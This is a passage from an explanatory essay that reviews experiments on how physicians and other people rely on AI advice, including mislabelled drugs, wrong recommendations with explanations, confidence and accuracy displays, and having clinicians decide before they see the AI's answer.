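| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. They also thought the useless drug worked. Only the physicians who tested the effective drug rated the AI's reliability, and their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more closely.

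Following the labels also made the labels look accurate. With the effective drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them got the drug. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

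Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. That seems a little harsh for the effective drug. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the margin of error for the difference in recovery is about 28 percentage points, so a doctor who trusted the AI could reasonably keep believing in a moderate difference. The belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse, because the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. The margin of error there is about 24 points, too small to support ratings of 47 and 68. Perhaps the physicians looked at the 70% recovery rate among treated patients and forgot to subtract the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

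The researchers also offer a more charitable interpretation. Doctors learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. This could justify giving the drug according to the labels, but it doesn't explain why they rated the useless drug so highly afterwards.

The result weakens one of the best arguments for outcome forecasts, that doctors can compare them with what happens to the patient. These physicians had 60 clear results and no other illnesses or treatments to confuse them. In a hospital, results come in over months, and doctors have much else to think about. Testing forecasts against outcomes therefore requires a record, which a computer will keep more reliably than a busy doctor relying on memory.

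A summarised forecast does this counting. Physicians shown "70% recover with the drug and 70% without it" would have known immediately that the drug was useless. Vinas's team didn't test such a summary, so their experiments don't show that doctors would ignore one. But a program that calculated it from these physicians' own decisions would soon have too little data, because clinicians who act on a wrong label record fewer and fewer of the cases that would show it is wrong. With the effective drug, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to estimate how such patients do without it.

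### Wrong advice with reasons attached

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). A simulated AI recommended a best choice two thirds of the time and a poor one the rest.

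| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Wrong, with four influential features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

Correct advice didn't significantly improve clinicians' scores, but wrong advice significantly lowered them overall. Scores were lowest when the wrong advice came with influential features, a simple kind of feature attribution. They were significantly lower than unaided scores, but not significantly lower than scores for wrong advice without an explanation. The experiment therefore shows that the explanation didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice, but not that it increased the harm.

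The display also included a simple outcome forecast for five drugs, showing the patient's chance of staying on each for at least three months and the risk of dropping out. The researchers gave the top drug a good forecast, a 70% to 80% chance of the patient staying on it, even when it was a poor choice. They left the rest of the list unchanged, so the clinicians could see reasonable alternatives. Real forecasts could fail in the same way. If one model produces both the recommendation and the forecasts, a mistake about a drug will appear in both, and the forecast will seem to confirm the advice.

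Even so, judged by the specialists' ratings, these clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so persuading them to be more sceptical would have solved only the smaller problem. If they had always taken the AI's first choice, they would have scored 0.667. The specialists' ratings are a strict standard in a field where good doctors often disagree.

Image explanations did no better at exposing a faulty diagnostic model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but fell when they were shown deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant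 features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Fok and Weld had allowed that an attribution could reveal such an obvious mismatch, but seeing it didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy.

A strange explanation can also make a doctor doubt good advice. In the insulin experiment with scrambled explanations, He and colleagues still showed clinicians the AI's dose but didn't tell them that anything was wrong with the explanations. The advice then helped less, perhaps because some clinicians believed the scrambled explanations while others noticed the problem and lost faith in a sensible dose. Explanations that arouse suspicion help only if they usually accompany wrong advice.

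### Telling people where the system is reliable

A system could instead warn users about the cases it often gets wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 American adults recruited online. The participants were not clinicians and the task was not medical. They judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours, and learned the right answer after each decision. Everyone except a control group received advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

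One group of participants saw only the AI's advice. Another also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, and a third saw its confidence in each answer. The fourth saw the AI's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about people in the same subgroup as the person in question. To create these subgroups, the researchers trained a decision tree to sort people according to where the AI tended to make mistakes.

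The table compares people's odds of following the advice with the odds for people who saw only the advice. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high. A "low" figure is below the AI's overall accuracy of 80%.

| Display | Correct answers | Odds of following correct advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of following wrong advice with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
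| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Record on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People who knew the AI's overall accuracy followed its advice somewhat more, apparently whether it was right or wrong. Their scores were not significantly better than those of people without AI. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. The confidence display and the record on similar cases both improved scores significantly compared with no AI.

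Most of that gain came from people trusting correct advice. Neither display significantly reduced how often they followed wrong advice overall. People rejected more of the errors that came with a low figure but accepted more of the errors that came with a high one.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) retells this experiment for a medical audience and describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. In those cases, people who saw the record had nearly twice the odds of following the wrong advice as people who saw the advice alone. The record looks better only when compared with the confidence display, and that difference was not significant. The record also had little chance to expose a confident error, because Behzad and colleagues picked cases so that whenever the AI's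 confidence was high, its record on similar people was also good.

The idea is still worth testing with clinicians, because a record of this kind would show how often the system had been right about patients like Ruth Silva, while a list of similar patients shows only what happened to them. A hospital could calculate this easily for diagnoses that a biopsy later confirms or rules out, but not for sepsis doses. For sepsis, it could instead report how often the system's blood pressure forecasts had been accurate for similar patients on the treatment they received. Such records need large groups, because if a system was right about 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

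The usefulness of confidence displays depends just as much on whether the stated confidence is right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's right answers had high confidence and its wrong answers had low confidence. When this pairing was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and people often accepted wrong answers marked with high confidence and rejected right answers marked with low confidence.

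The 20 points are close to a best case. In the puzzles that Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, confidence was high only when the answer was correct, and no real system separates its right and wrong answers so cleanly. A system that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is still wrong in three of every ten cases in which it is 70% confident.

Recent tests with clinicians have mostly measured how they feel about the display. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of infected areas on spinal scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Faster, more trusting reviews would be a problem if the outlines were wrong, and neither trust nor speed shows whether physicians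 caught more of the errors.

Clinicians' own confidence is no better as a warning sign. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians' confidence didn't follow the accuracy of their AI diagnostic aid. The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, though some of that gap may exist because the aid failed on harder cases. The developers now plan to show how certain the model is.

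### Explanations that clinicians don't open

A busy doctor won't read an explanation for every patient. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina and had tried a mock-up AI tool that rated patients' risk of treatment failure (*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*). One participant said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the AI's rating matched their own.

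This was one person's account of what they would do, and some colleagues had other reasons to look. One, for instance, wanted to know how much of the risk came from homelessness so that social workers could help with housing. But the habit is plausible, and the Norwegian clinicians who assessed infants for cerebral palsy behaved similarly.

It is also efficient, as long as the doctor and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose there are two options for each of 100 patients, and the doctor alone would choose wrongly for 20 patients and the AI for 10.

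| | Mostly separate errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Only the AI wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |

If the doctor opens explanations only after disagreeing with the AI, she examines eight of its ten errors when she and the AI mostly make different mistakes, but only two when they mostly make the same ones. In the second case, she accepts the other eight without reading the explanations, and agreeing with the AI probably makes her more confident in them.

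A doctor and an AI are likely to make the same errors when the model learns from doctors' past decisions, as DITTO's treatment recommender did. They can also do so when both rely on the same faulty laboratory result, or when the record lacks information that the doctor doesn't have either. A system could reduce the risk by displaying some warnings automatically, such as a notice that few similar patients received the recommended treatment. A hospital could also have a colleague review a random sample of the cases in which the doctor and AI agreed.

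Clinicians may look at explanations even less often as they get used to a system. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia, who wanted explanations mainly for complex or unfamiliar situations and expected to need them less as they got to know a system. When the researchers showed them two methods that gave different reasons for the same alert, they weren't much troubled, provided the alert was accurate. The alerts in these examples were all accurate, but clinicians at the bedside don't yet know whether an alert is accurate when they have to respond to it.

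Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, point out that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs. In the table above, when the errors are mostly shared, the AI is right in 12 of the 14 disagreements, so a doctor who knew this would usually defer to it. But *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents thought that physicians who disagree with an AI would keep to their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. Asking a colleague is sensible, especially if the colleague hasn't yet seen the AI's answer.

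### Forming a judgement before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to hide the advice until the clinician has made a decision. Many of the physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), who had tried a decision-support system, preferred to complete their own assessment and then use the system to question it. Others started with the system's advice because it gave them a direction.

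*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings or endoscopy images. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Accuracy rose by a pooled 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the abstract gives the gain as 2 points.

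When the AI contradicted them, participants changed their diagnosis only 28% of the time. This protected them well from wrong advice, since those who started with the right diagnosis kept it several times as often as they gave it up. But those who started with a wrong diagnosis also kept it more often than they accepted the AI's correct one.

The paper reports a 28% rate of "appropriate reliance", which sounds worse than it is. When the doctor's initial diagnosis and the AI's advice are both correct, Cabitza and colleagues count the case as appropriate only if the doctor then becomes more confident. A doctor who was already certain can't become more confident, so the case counts as a failure even though both were right.

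Dermatologists were even more likely to keep their first answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong in 569 cases. The dermatologists kept their correct answer in 487 of these (85.6%) and abandoned it after the AI's wrong advice in the other 82. In another 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the correct answer in only 139 of these (10.0%), leaving 1,245 mistakes uncorrected.

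Deciding first may not cause this stubbornness. Neither result compares clinicians who decided first with clinicians who saw the advice immediately, and specialists might have trusted their own judgement in either order. A 2026 experiment on matching faces, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, suggests the order may contribute. People who had judged first were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when they gave in to correct advice, they felt no more confident than when they made mistakes.

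Whether to make clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice therefore depends on whether following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice is more common and does more harm. Deciding first suits a system that is often wrong, or a decision in which following bad advice would be dangerous. With a very accurate system, it may mostly help doctors hold on to their own mistakes. It also doesn't prevent errors that the doctor and the AI share, because the AI's answer then confirms the doctor's.

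Another approach is to help people judge their own reliability. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested this outside medicine by training people to match their confidence to their accuracy. They then relied on the AI more appropriately, and their final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's. People without the training did not beat the AI. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, perhaps because the trained participants were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 75% for the AI. For this to work in medicine, clinicians would need regular feedback on their own decisions, which dermatologists can get from biopsies but doctors treating sepsis seldom get.
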